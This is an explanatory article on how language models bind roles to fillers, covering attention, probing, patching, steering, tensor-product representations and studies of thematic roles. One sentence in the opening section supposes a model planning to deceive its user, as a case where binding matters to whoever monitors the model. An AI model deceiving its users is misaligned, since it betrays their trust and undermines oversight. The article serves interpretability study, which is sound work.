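# Role-filler binding failures in language models and what interpretability reveals about them

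## What is role-filler binding, and how can it be studied inside a language model?

Role-filler binding is the ability to keep each item in a description tied to the part it plays there. Cognitive scientists and neural-network researchers have argued about it for decades. Since about 2023 it has also become a topic in the study of large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A two-clause text, close to one that Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, use in their experiments, is enough to show the problem:

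*Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam. Who loves pie?*

If a text says "Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam" and the question is "Who loves pie?", the answer is Ann. If the text says "Ann loves jam, Pete loves pie", the answer is Pete. A system that kept only an unordered list of the words (Ann, Pete, loves, loves, pie, jam) would have the same list for both texts, so it would give the same answer to both and get one wrong. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, make the same point with digits: the sequences 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1 produce the same unordered collection.

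A role is a place in a structure, and a filler is the item that occupies it. In "Ann loves pie", Ann fills the role of the one who loves, and pie fills the role of the thing loved. Binding keeps each filler with its own role when several are present. Much of the research uses the terms "entity" for the thing described and "attribute" for what the text says about it, so binding means keeping each attribute with its own entity.

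Role-filler binding takes several forms. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, start with entities and attributes. A reader of "a green square and a blue circle" should bind green to the square and blue to the circle. In a sentence about an action, the roles are the agent, who acts, and the patient, who undergoes the action. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, point out that a model planning to deceive its user and a user planning to deceive the model involve the same concepts, but the difference matters to anyone monitoring the model. Programs bind variables to values, as in x = 3, y = 7. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, mention a coding agent that must not confuse the pair lock–balance with the pair mutex–queue, which is easy to do because a mutex is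 a kind of lock.

The Ann and Pete text and "the doctor treated the nurse" pose slightly different tasks. In the Ann and Pete text, pie can't be the one who loves, so the roles are obvious and the difficulty is matching each word to its clause. "The doctor treated the nurse" has only one clause, and either person could fill either role. A model might succeed at one task and fail at the other, so a result about foods and names may not hold for doctors and nurses.

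Critics long doubted that neural networks could bind in any principled way. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) still blamed this inability for networks generalising to new situations less well than people do.

### Wrong pairing versus missing knowledge

A binding failure is an output that pairs items from the input wrongly, even though the input contains the right answer. For example, "Pete loves pie" is a binding failure if the text mentions Pete but says that someone else loves pie. "Susan loves pie" is a different kind of mistake if the text never mentions Susan. If the text never says who loves pie, a wrong answer isn't a binding failure either, because the model lacks the information.

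Feng and Steinhardt's main task requires both kinds of knowledge. The model reads that Alice is in the capital of France and Bob is in the capital of Thailand, and must name Bob's city. The link from Thailand to Bangkok is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while the model reads a prompt. The link from Bob to Thailand exists only in this prompt, so the model has to carry it in its activations, the numbers it computes afresh for every input. If the model answers "Paris", the binding has failed. If it answers "Chiang Mai", it has bound Bob to Thailand correctly but named the wrong capital.

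To study binding alone, experimenters make the pairings arbitrary, so the model can't use what it learnt in training to infer one word from the other. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) pair eight nouns with eight action words at random on every trial, add 64 random tokens of clutter, and ask for the action that goes with one noun. Guessing from the whole pool of 25 action words would succeed 4% of the time, while guessing among the eight in the prompt would succeed 12.5% of the time. A model that has kept the words but lost the pairings should therefore score roughly 12.5%.

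### The parts of a transformer that matter here

Nearly all the models in this research are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Qwen3.6-27B, one of the models Dawlah and colleagues examine, has 64 layers and vectors of 5,120 numbers.

Each token position has one running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and leaving out a rescaling step, layer $\ell$ does this:

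$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h'_\ell$ is the stream just after attention adds its output. Because layers only add to the stream, the final vector is the original token vector plus a sum of contributions, and researchers can study what each one did.

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has a number of attention heads working side by side, and each head computes three shorter vectors at every position: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The query works like a search term, the key like the label on a drawer and the value like what is in the drawer. The weight that position $t$ gives to position $s$ is

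$$a_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_r / \sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The head adds up the values according to these weights, applies one more linear map, and writes the result into the stream at $t$.

The sum runs only over positions up to $t$ because these models cannot attend to later positions. The vector at "Ann" therefore cannot contain information about "pie", which the model has not yet reached, but the vector at "pie" can contain information about Ann. At the end of the question, a head's query could then match the first "pie", and the value from that position could deliver "Ann". Gur-Arieh and colleagues read the earlier research as showing roughly this pattern, in which information about a clause's other entities collects at the last one. One proposal for how the model marks the two as a pair is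 a shared internal tag, the binding ID.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work on each position separately, multiplying its vector by a matrix, applying a simple nonlinear function and multiplying by a second matrix. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe research that treats these layers as a memory for facts, with attention carrying the retrieved fact to where it is needed. So, roughly, MLP layers supply the link between Thailand and Bangkok, and attention handles the link between Bob and Thailand.

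At the last position a final matrix turns the vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

If the logit for "Ann" exceeds the logit for "Pete" by 1, the model gives Ann about 2.7 times the probability it gives Pete. In many experiments, researchers report this logit difference between the right answer and a competing wrong answer.

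### Probes, patching and steering

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a piece of information from a model's internal vectors while the model itself stays frozen. To probe for the pie-lover, a researcher writes a large number of texts like the one about Ann and Pete, with names and foods shuffled, and ends each with a question. The researcher saves the residual-stream vector $h$ at the last token of some layer and fits

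$$\hat{y} = \text{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

to predict the right name. If the probe does well on fresh texts, the vector contains something from which a linear map can extract the answer.

Even that modest claim needs controls, since a probe might beat chance by detecting only which names occur or which came last. Ravulapalli and colleagues therefore hold the statements fixed and change only the question, so that a correct probe must answer Ann to "Who loves pie?" and Pete to "Who loves jam?". A probe that tracks only presence or recency gives the same answer to both, and over all the questions it scores no better than a random pick among the listed items. The probe beat that level on 15 of their 16 models. Barez and colleagues warn that a powerful nonlinear probe may compute the answer itself instead of finding it in the vector, and that a low score may only mean the probe was too weak.

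Patching, or an interchange intervention, replaces an internal vector in one run with the one from another run, to see what it causes. Feng and Steinhardt's procedure, carried over to the running example, goes like this:

1. Run the model on "Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam" and save its vectors.
2. Run it on "Tim loves tea, Sue loves ale" and save those too.
3. Return to the first run and overwrite the vectors at "pie" with the ones from "tea", leaving all the other saved vectors as they were.
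4. Ask what Ann loves.

If the model still answers "pie", overwriting the vectors had no effect on its answer to this question. If it answers "tea", the new vectors encoded the food, and whatever links the food to Ann still worked after the replacement. Freezing the other vectors prevents the change at "pie" from altering those at "Pete" and "jam" before the model reaches the question.

The choice of the second text affects what the experiment can show. Suppose the second text is "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", the question is again "Who loves pie?", and the researcher transplants the vector at the end of the question from some middle layer. If that vector encodes "look in the second clause", the model will now answer Pete, who is in the second clause of the original. If it encodes "Ann", the model will answer Ann, which is also the original answer, so the result looks the same as no effect.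 Gur-Arieh and colleagues use longer lists, built so that each of their hypotheses predicts a different word and none predicts the original answer.

Patching gives causal evidence, which probing does not, but that evidence is incomplete. Patching one place at a time generally cannot show whether an effect would stay the same if another part of the model changed. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, give the hypothetical example of a head whose swapped output moves a logit difference by 0.5, but might not do so after an earlier head had changed. When they tested a well-studied connection between two heads in the small model GPT-2, the effect shifted by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. That is reassuring, but the test covered only one connection in an old model, and they call the result exploratory.

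A transplanted vector may also be unlike anything the model produces on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that this happens across a wide range of methods. It also gives synthetic examples in which such a vector activates a hidden pathway and the output confirms the researcher's hypothesis for the wrong reason. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes in its literature review that researchers disagree about how often this spoils real experiments. Null results also need care, because a model can store the same information in two places, so overwriting one copy may change nothing.

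Steering adds a chosen vector to the residual stream and lets the remaining layers run:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ controls how much of $v$ is added. Researchers often compute $v$ as the average vector over texts where the answer is Pete minus the average over texts where the answer is Ann. If adding $v$ changes the answer from Ann to Pete, and adding a random vector of the same length does not, then the change depends on the direction of $v$, not just its length.

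A steering vector applied late enough in the model can correct an answer by raising the score of a word, without changing the binding. Ravulapalli and colleagues did this as a check on their code. At the final block, they added the difference between the output directions of two answer words, which corrected 99% to 100% of the errors but gave no evidence about binding. A better test is to ask the model about both the pie and the jam. If the vector makes "Pete" more likely as the answer to both questions, it has only promoted the name. A change to the binding should make "Pete" more likely for one and less likely for the other. Dawlah and colleagues use this idea in their steering test. They apply the same vector to sentences where a person is the agent and to sentences where the same person is the patient, and count only the change in the gap between the two.

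### Decodable versus used

Information is decodable if a probe can read it from the model, and used if it affects the model's output. A successful probe does not show that the model uses what the probe found, and a model that answers wrongly may still contain the correct answer. Ravulapalli and colleagues call an error a legible failure when the model gives the wrong word but the correct binding is still decodable.

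A small counterexample from Ravulapalli and Chadha shows that a model can answer wrongly without losing information between the vector and the output, although the phrase suggests otherwise. Let $Z$ be 0 when the right answer is Ann and 1 when it is Pete, each half the time. Let the final vector be $Z$ itself, and let the logits for Ann and Pete be $(0, Z - 2)$. The logits are then $(0, -2)$ when Ann is right and $(0, -1)$ when Pete is right. The model is wrong whenever the answer is Pete, but only because it picks the larger logit, which is always Ann's. A probe on the final vector gets every one of those cases right. The output also still contains the information, since the model gives Ann 88% when Ann is right and 73% when Pete is right, and anyone who knew this rule could read the correct answer off the probabilities.

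Examining the probe more closely does not show what the model uses either. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split the direction of a probe that separates true statements from false ones into smaller features. The features that aligned best with the probe did not necessarily drive the model's behaviour, and finding the ones that did required intervention.

For Ann and Pete, the intervention would be a single edit along the probe's direction that makes the model answer "Pete" to "Who loves pie?" and "Ann" to "Who loves jam?". Even a successful edit would not show that the model uses this direction when nobody intervenes, as Ravulapalli and Chadha caution about their own steering results.

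## Why did critics doubt that neural networks could bind roles to fillers?

In the 1980s a growing number of psychologists and computer scientists took up connectionism, which tried to explain the mind as a network of simple units that pass activity to one another along weighted connections. Their opponents, who called their own view Classical, explained thinking as the manipulation of symbols, much as in a computer. In the best-known attack on connectionism, *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that networks could not explain an everyday fact about thought unless they implemented symbols.

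Certain abilities come together. Any native speaker of English who knows how to say that John loves the girl also knows how to say that the girl loves John. Someone who had learnt English by memorising a phrase book might well know only one of these, because they could have learnt one page and skipped the next. Fodor and Pylyshyn call the absence of such gaps systematicity.

Grammar explains why people who understand one sentence also understand related ones. A speaker who knows that a noun phrase, a transitive verb and another noun phrase make a sentence, and that "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, can form four sentences with "loves", including "John loves John" and "the girl loves the girl". If each sentence were a single sign with no parts, understanding one would give no reason to expect someone to understand another, just as knowing the word "rabbit" doesn't imply knowing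 "tree". Fodor and Pylyshyn apply the same argument to thoughts. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, so they conclude that the two thoughts must consist of the same parts, arranged differently. They were willing to bet that most animals are like this too, and that an animal that could learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle could also learn to choose one of a triangle larger than a square.

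Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network can implement a Turing machine, and therefore any symbol system, including one that binds roles to fillers. But they argued that the explanation of systematicity would then lie in the symbols, and the network would only be the material they ran on. Their inference from systematicity to symbols depends on there being no better explanation, and they wrote that no other seemed to be available. Most of the debate that followed was about whether Paul Smolensky, a connectionist, had found one.

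### The superposition problem

A network could do without symbols by having a separate unit for each person in each role. "John loves Mary" would then switch on units for John-as-agent, loves and Mary-as-patient, while "Mary loves John" would switch on a different set. Fodor and Pylyshyn showed that this works for one sentence but fails when the network must represent two at once. If someone believes that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally, the active units are John-as-agent, Bill-as-agent, loves, hates, Mary-as-patient and Sally-as-patient. The same units are active for the belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary, because the Mary-as-patient unit doesn't indicate whether she is loved or hated.

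More specific units, such as John-as-lover-of-Mary, would separate the two beliefs, but the network would then need about as many units as the language has sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has roughly as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe. The specific units would also be independent of each other, like entries in a phrase book, so a network could have John-as-agent but lack John-as-patient.

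The confusion between the two beliefs is an instance of the superposition problem, which the neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg made well known in the 1980s. Networks usually represent two things at once by adding their patterns of activity, and the sum loses the grouping. If Ann is the vector (1, 0) and Bob is (0, 1), then "Ann loves Bob" and "Bob loves Ann" are both represented by (1, 1) plus the vector for "loves".

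Von der Malsburg's own solution was to have units that describe the same object fire at the same time. *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (Marcus, 1998) mentions networks that bind this way, and others that attach a shared identification code to a role and its filler. This code is a forerunner of the binding ID that researchers now look for in language models.

### Smolensky's tensor products

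Many networks of the time avoided the problem by giving each role its own bank of units. NETtalk, which learnt to pronounce written English, had seven banks, one for each letter position. In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures in Connectionist Systems*, Smolensky (1990) wanted roles, like fillers, to be patterns of activity, with all the roles sharing the same units. He began the work as a reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn.

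The method represents each filler as a vector $f$ and each role as a vector $r$. To bind them, the network multiplies every component of one by every component of the other, which gives a table of numbers called the tensor product or outer product:

$$(f \otimes r)_{ij} = f_i \, r_j$$

To represent a whole structure, it adds up the tables for all the pairs:

$$T = \sum_k f_k \otimes r_k$$

Take Ann = (1, 0) and Bob = (0, 1) again. Let the role of the one who loves be $r_1 = (1, 0)$ and the role of the one loved be $r_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. With fillers down the side and roles along the top, "Ann loves Bob" is

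$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0.8\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\0.6 & 0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

and "Bob loves Ann" is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0.8\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0.8\\1 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

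The plain sum was the same for both sentences, and the tables are different.

A code is no use unless something can read it. The simplest way to find out who does the loving is to multiply the table by the role's own vector, $r_1$. For "Ann loves Bob" this gives

$$T r_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0.6\end{pmatrix} = \text{Ann} + 0.6\,\text{Bob}$$

Ann comes back, but so does a good deal of Bob. This leakage is crosstalk. It arises because the two role vectors point in partly the same direction, and Smolensky gives its size exactly. When the network reads role $i$ with its own vector, the filler of role $j$ intrudes with relative weight

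$$\frac{r_j \cdot r_i}{r_i \cdot r_i} = \cos\theta_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert r_j \rVert}{\lVert r_i \rVert}$$

where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the two role vectors. Both have length 1 here and the cosine of the angle is 0.6. If the roles were at right angles there would be no crosstalk, and if they were nearly parallel the network could hardly distinguish lover from loved.

A different reading vector removes the crosstalk altogether. The dual vector $u_1$ is one whose product with $r_1$ is 1 and whose product with $r_2$ is 0. For these roles it is (1, −0.75), since $0.6 - 0.75 \times 0.8 = 0$. Then

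$$T u_1 = \text{Ann}\,(r_1 \cdot u_1) + \text{Bob}\,(r_2 \cdot u_1) = \text{Ann}$$

In the same way $u_2 = (0, 1.25)$ returns Bob and nothing else.

Dual vectors exist only if the roles are linearly independent, meaning that no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. Suppose the sentence needs a third role, with vector $r_3 = (0, 1)$. A vector that reads only the first role must now have a dot product of 0 with both $r_2$ and $r_3$. Because $r_3$ is (0, 1), the vector's second component must be 0, and because $r_2$ is (0.6, 0.8), its first component must then be 0 too. That leaves only (0, 0), which also has a dot product of 0 with $r_1$ and so cannot read the first role. If the network kept using $u_1$, the third filler would leak into the answer with weight −0.75. In general, a network can read $n$ roles exactly only if the role vectors have at least $n$ components. With fewer, it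 can still store the pairs, but some of them will interfere when it reads them back.

Independent role vectors don't help if the roles are badly chosen. In "Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam", suppose the only roles are lover and loved. The sentence is then represented as Ann⊗lover + pie⊗loved + Pete⊗lover + jam⊗loved, and swapping the foods leaves this sum unchanged. Smolensky makes the same point with letters. If the roles are first and second position, then "ab" and "cd" added together are identical to "ad" and "cb" added together. This ambiguity goes away if *a* fills the role "followed by *b*" instead. Similarly, Ann would fill the role "lover of pie".

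Smolensky can make the vector for "lover of pie" from a vector for "lover" and a vector for "pie", using another tensor product. A new combination therefore doesn't need a new unit, unlike in the scheme Fodor and Pylyshyn objected to, where the list of units grew rapidly. But every further product multiplies the number of units, so the network can still become very large.

With vectors of 1,000 components, one product has a million entries and a product of three has a billion. Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations, from the 1990s, keep everything at the original length. They bind with circular convolution, which adds up the entries of the outer product along its wrapped-around diagonals:

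$$(r \circledast f)_k = \sum_{j=0}^{n-1} r_j \, f_{(k-j) \bmod n}$$

A bound pair of 1,000-component vectors therefore still has 1,000 components, as does a sum of such pairs. This compression loses information, so reading a role gives only a noisy copy of its filler. The system must then compare that copy with the known fillers and pick the nearest. *Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2026) places the scheme in a family called vector symbolic architectures, whose common weakness is that interference grows as they store more.

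### Are the parts really there?

In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, Fodor and McLaughlin (1991; first published 1990) presented Smolensky with a dilemma. If connectionism can't account for systematicity, it is no basis for a theory of the mind. If it accounts for systematicity through processes that respond to the parts of a representation, it is at best a way of implementing a Classical theory. Smolensky hoped tensor products would avoid both outcomes.

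Fodor and McLaughlin had two objections. The first was that the table with entries 1, 0, 0.6 and 0.8 doesn't have parts in the way a sentence does. Whenever the written sentence "Ann loves Bob" occurs, the word "Ann" occurs too, and can have effects of its own. The table contains only four numbers, and none of them is a symbol for Ann. The second objection was that systematicity isn't an accident, so a theory must explain why minds have to be systematic, not just show that a network could be built that way.

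Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, summarises Smolensky's answer as the claim that mental representations are vectors that encode Classical trees, the branching diagrams of a sentence's structure. Fodor was not persuaded. Smolensky had already described the position he was aiming for in his 1990 paper. He held that symbolic structure is a real and useful description of what the network processes, but that the processing itself is parallel and continuous, and symbolic rules only approximate it.

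The objection about parts resembles the distinction between information that can be decoded from a network and information the network uses. A dual vector is a linear probe, and its success shows only that Ann can be decoded from the table. But if a later unit has the dual vector as its incoming weights, Ann's contribution to the table changes what that unit does, which seems enough for a part to count as a cause. The objection about necessity is harder to answer, because the algebra doesn't force a network that encodes Ann as a lover to encode her as loved in the same way. Classical systems aren't obviously better off, though, since a programmer could write a grammar that accepts "John" only as a subject. Lormand (1991), in *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, held that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument fails but that the supposed counterexamples, including Smolensky's, don't refute their conclusion.

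### Marcus's argument about variables

Marcus objected that even if a network can represent bindings, it may not be able to learn them from examples. A role here is a variable that accepts any filler, including one that has never filled it before. For example, a listener who has never heard the name "Dweezil" can still tell who loved whom in "Dweezil loved himself".

Marcus trained a network with ten input, ten hidden and ten output units to copy binary numbers. The network learnt the task when trained on all 1,024 numbers, but when trained only on the even ones, which end in 0, it still gave 0 as the last digit for inputs ending in 1. Changing the learning rate, the order of the examples or the number of hidden units or layers did not fix this. Marcus also trained a simple recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word and predicts the next word, on sentences such as "a rose is a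 rose" and "a tulip is a tulip". Given "a blicket is a", it did not predict "blicket".

The reason lies in the training rule. Back-propagation, the standard method, changes the weight from unit $i$ to output unit $j$ by

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta \, \delta_j \, a_i$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $a_i$ is the activity of unit $i$ and $\delta_j$ depends on the error at output unit $j$. An input unit that is never active has $a_i = 0$, so its outgoing weights never change. And $\delta_j$ takes no account of the other output units, so learning to produce "rose" after "a rose is a" does nothing for the weights into "blicket". By this reasoning, 999 trained words would not help with the thousandth.

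The last digit was always 0 in the training data, so continuing that pattern is a reasonable inference, though not the one people make. Marcus did not claim that such networks were making a mistake. The result also depends on giving each word its own unit. Marcus replied, correctly, that any fixed set of features leaves some possible features outside the training examples, but how much this matters depends on how often real inputs have those features. A transformer splits "blicket" into word pieces that appeared in its training data and applies the same attention weights at every position, so it can copy a piece without having learnt a separate rule for that word. Marcus's proof does not cover word pieces or shared attention weights, and later training experiments have reopened the question even for multilayer perceptrons.

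### What would count as evidence

By 1994, researchers had offered many networks as answers to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Niklasson and van Gelder observed in *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) that it was generally unclear whether these networks were answers. Part of the difficulty is that both sides can cite good performance as support. If a network handles every role reversal and every new filler, a Classicist can say that it has implemented symbols.

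Bad performance is easier to interpret than good performance. A model that reliably answers questions about "John loves the girl" but not about "the girl loves John", or that fails when a familiar word appears in an unfamiliar role, lacks the systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn attribute to people. A single failure under heavy load is much weaker evidence, because Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that limited memory can cause errors even in a sound symbol system.

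Determining how a successful model works requires examining its internal states. Marcus suggests comparing a network with a specific symbolic procedure to see whether they make the same predictions and whether their intermediate states correspond. If a model used the same vector for Ann as lover and as loved, and replacing that vector changed its answers in both cases as the symbolic procedure predicts, that would favour the Classical reading. If the model mostly succeeded but confused fillers more often when their role vectors were more alike, the errors would look like Smolensky's crosstalk, which there is no reason to expect from a store of discrete symbols. Researchers have since tested how well tensor products fit the internal vectors of language models.

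### Attention as soft binding

Dhayalkar argues that transformers already contain an approximate form of this machinery. In an attention head, the key at each position acts as a role and the value acts as a filler. The query is the role to look up, and the attention weights perform a soft unbinding, which returns a blend of fillers instead of a single one. The residual stream adds up the results, as Smolensky's table adds up its pairs.

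For a simplified kind of attention the match is exact. Leave out the softmax, so that each value counts in proportion to the product of its key with the query. The head's output is then

$$\sum_s (q \cdot k_s)\, v_s = \Big(\sum_s v_s \otimes k_s\Big)\, q$$

The bracket on the right is a tensor product code in which the values are the fillers and the keys are the roles. Multiplying it by the query $q$ reads out the fillers, each weighted by how well its key matches the query. If Ann has the key (1, 0) and Bob has the key (0.6, 0.8), the query (1, 0) returns Ann plus 0.6 Bob, as before.

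The softmax can reduce crosstalk or increase it. With the same numbers, ordinary attention gives Ann a weight of 0.57 and Bob 0.43. If the query vector is ten times as long, Ann gets 0.94 and Bob 0.06, although the keys are no further apart. Even if the keys were at right angles, the shorter query would still give Bob 0.33. So how well a head separates two roles depends on the length of its query as well as on how similar the roles' keys are.

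Dhayalkar states three conditions under which attention comes closest to true binding: the keys are nearly at right angles to one another, each query puts most of its weight on a few positions, and normalisation keeps the geometry of the vectors consistent. Real models only partly meet these conditions. Learned keys overlap, one head often does several jobs, attention can spread over many positions, and successive layers mix roles with fillers. Dhayalkar suggests that this is why models confuse variables, but the argument is conceptual. Showing that crosstalk between keys causes particular errors would require measurements of actual heads.

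The analogy also doesn't explain how a key gets the right role. To answer "Who loves pie?" in one step, a head must attend to a position whose key encodes "lover of pie" and whose value encodes Ann. The position of "Ann" can't supply that key because "pie" comes later, and attention can't reach later tokens. Either an earlier layer has to copy Ann's identity forward to "pie", or the model has to find "pie" first and then follow some link back to Ann.

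## Do language models represent who did what to whom?

"The tiger punched the panther" and "the panther was punched by the tiger" describe the same event. In both, the tiger has the thematic role of agent and the panther has the role of patient. Thematic roles are easy to confuse with grammar and word order. In the active sentence, the agent is also the grammatical subject and the first noun. In the passive sentence, the panther is the subject and comes first, but the tiger is still the agent. A model that records only which noun came first therefore doesn't represent who punched whom, but testing it only on active sentences wouldn't reveal this.

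Two recent studies report different but compatible findings on whether language models represent who did what to whom. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) found little trace of thematic roles in the vectors that models compute for whole sentences. Zhang and McCoy found that such vectors fit Smolensky's tensor products well, and that simple probes can read the subject and object from them. Both findings can hold mainly because Zhang and McCoy fitted their tensor products to active sentences of one fixed form.

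### Similar vectors for opposite events

Denning and colleagues started from 94 active sentences such as "the lawyer saved the author". The sentences are reversible, meaning that either person could plausibly save the other, so general knowledge doesn't give away the agent. For each one they wrote four variants, crossing active or passive form with who does the saving:

| | Active | Passive |
|---|---|---|
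| The lawyer saves the author | The attorney rescued the writer | The author was saved by the lawyer |
| The author saves the lawyer | The author saved the lawyer | The attorney was rescued by the writer |

Two of the variants use near-synonyms, so the main comparison is between the two that keep the original words. The passive "The author was saved by the lawyer" keeps the original roles, while "The author saved the lawyer" swaps them without changing the sentence's form. If a model's vectors mainly reflected who did what to whom, the passive would be closer to the original than the swapped sentence would be.

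The models were BERT and GPT-2 Small, with just over 100 million parameters each, and the much larger Llama 2 7B and Persimmon 8B. All four were trained only to predict words, without further training on human feedback. For BERT, which attends in both directions, the researchers used the vector at a special marker that stands for the whole text. In the other three, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so they used the vector at the full stop, where the whole sentence is available. They then measured how closely the vectors pointed in the same direction.

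In all four models, the role-swapped sentence was closer to the original than the passive was. The effect was weakest in Llama 2, where the researchers estimate that it would appear in 77% to 91% of sentence sets. The 120 people they recruited to rate the similarity of sentence pairs instead rated the passive as closer. They judged "the author saved the lawyer" to be no closer to the original than "the attorney was rescued by the writer", which differs from the original in form, wording and roles. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because asking people to rate similarity invites them to think about meaning, while the models were given no instructions.

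It would be a mistake to conclude that the roles are missing. Similarity depends on what takes up most of a vector, and a probe can read information that takes up very little. Suppose a model bound its roles perfectly by Smolensky's method and also recorded the form of the sentence, with strength $w$:

$$h = \text{lawyer} \otimes \text{agent} + \text{author} \otimes \text{patient} + \text{saved} \otimes \text{verb} + w\,\text{active}$$

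Suppose every component has length 1 before the multiplication by $w$, and different components are at right angles. The role-swapped sentence shares the verb and the form with the original, so the cosine similarity between the two is $(1 + w^2)/(3 + w^2)$. The passive shares everything except the form, so its similarity to the original is $3/(3 + w^2)$. With $w = 2$, the similarities are 0.71 and 0.43. The role-swapped sentence is much closer to the original, as in the experiment, yet a linear probe could identify the agent of every sentence without error.

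### Searching for the roles

Denning and colleagues saw this possibility and ran a second experiment to look for roles in any part of the vector. They wrote 1,200 sentences about events such as giving, in twelve constructions ranging from "The man gave the woman the milk" to "It was the woman who the milk was given to by the man". They then trained a linear classifier to tell whether two sentences had the same roles or reversed roles, using the difference between the sentences' vectors. They trained it on ten constructions and tested it on the other two, so it could not succeed by using a pattern specific to one construction.

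Guessing would give 50%, and most layers scored below 60%. Layer 5 of GPT-2 did best, averaging somewhere between 59% and 67%. Its score ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which two constructions the researchers held out, so what the classifier learned did not transfer reliably to the held-out constructions. As a rough human comparison, about 70% of raters gave the higher similarity score to the pair with matching roles.

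The classifier's task may have been unnecessarily hard, though. Suppose that a vector shifts by $d$ when the man is the agent and by $-d$ when the woman is. Ignoring differences of construction, two sentences with the same agent differ by 0, and two with opposite agents differ by $2d$ or $-2d$, depending on the order of subtraction. A linear classifier has a single boundary, so it cannot put both $2d$ and $-2d$ on one side and 0 on the other. Unless the order of subtraction was consistent, the classifier could miss roles that a probe trained to name the agent would find. The low average is therefore weak evidence that the roles are absent, although the near-perfect scores on some constructions show that the classifier could sometimes do the task.

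Attention heads gave a clearer result. In this test, the classifier received the attention weights between the main words of each sentence. The test was possible only for BERT, because the agent sometimes comes after the verb and the other models cannot attend to later words. Using the best of BERT's 144 heads, in layer 11, the classifier got 79% right, and its accuracy barely depended on how much the two constructions differed. In this head, the verb attended more to the agent than to the patient in most constructions, wherever the two appeared in the sentence.

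So BERT computes something close to thematic roles. Since a head copies information from the words it attends to, some information about roles should enter the residual stream at the verb, even if little of it reaches the marker for the whole text. Denning and colleagues did not intervene on the head, so they don't know whether it affects BERT's predictions. The result also doesn't show that models with backward-only attention, which include nearly all chatbots, have such heads.

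### Fitting tensor products to sentences

Zhang and McCoy instead assumed a particular code and checked how well it fit. The method goes back to work on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. In *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018) found that tensor products closely matched the vectors of some networks trained to repeat strings of digits. For four networks trained on ordinary sentences, however, an unordered collection of words did nearly as well.

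All of Zhang and McCoy's sentences have the form "the carpenter will see the magician", with 77 occupations and five verbs, which makes 29,645 combinations. Their encoder learns a vector $f$ for each word and a vector $r$ for each of the roles subject, verb and object. It binds them with the tensor product, adds up the three pairs, and applies a linear map $W$ and a constant $b$ to reach the size of the model's own vector:

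$$\hat{h} = W\,\text{vec}\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

Here "vec" means writing the table of numbers as one long list. $R^2$ measures the fit as the share of the variation between sentences that the encoder reproduces. On sentences left out of the fitting, $R^2$ at the full stop in the last layer was 0.71 for Qwen3-8B, 0.64 for OLMo-2-13B and 0.74 for GPT-OSS-20B. For three embedding models, which are built to turn a text into one vector for uses such as search, it was between 0.90 and 0.94.

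The fitted encoder also yields probes with no further training. To find the subject, Zhang and McCoy approximately invert $W$, apply the dual vector for the subject role, and choose the word whose vector best matches the result. With the embedding model ModernBERT, this identifies the right subject 90% of the time, compared with 99% for an ordinary trained probe and 1.3% for a random guess among 77 nouns. With EmbeddingGemma, both kinds of probe are almost perfect. The constructed probes also largely match the trained ones on the three language models.

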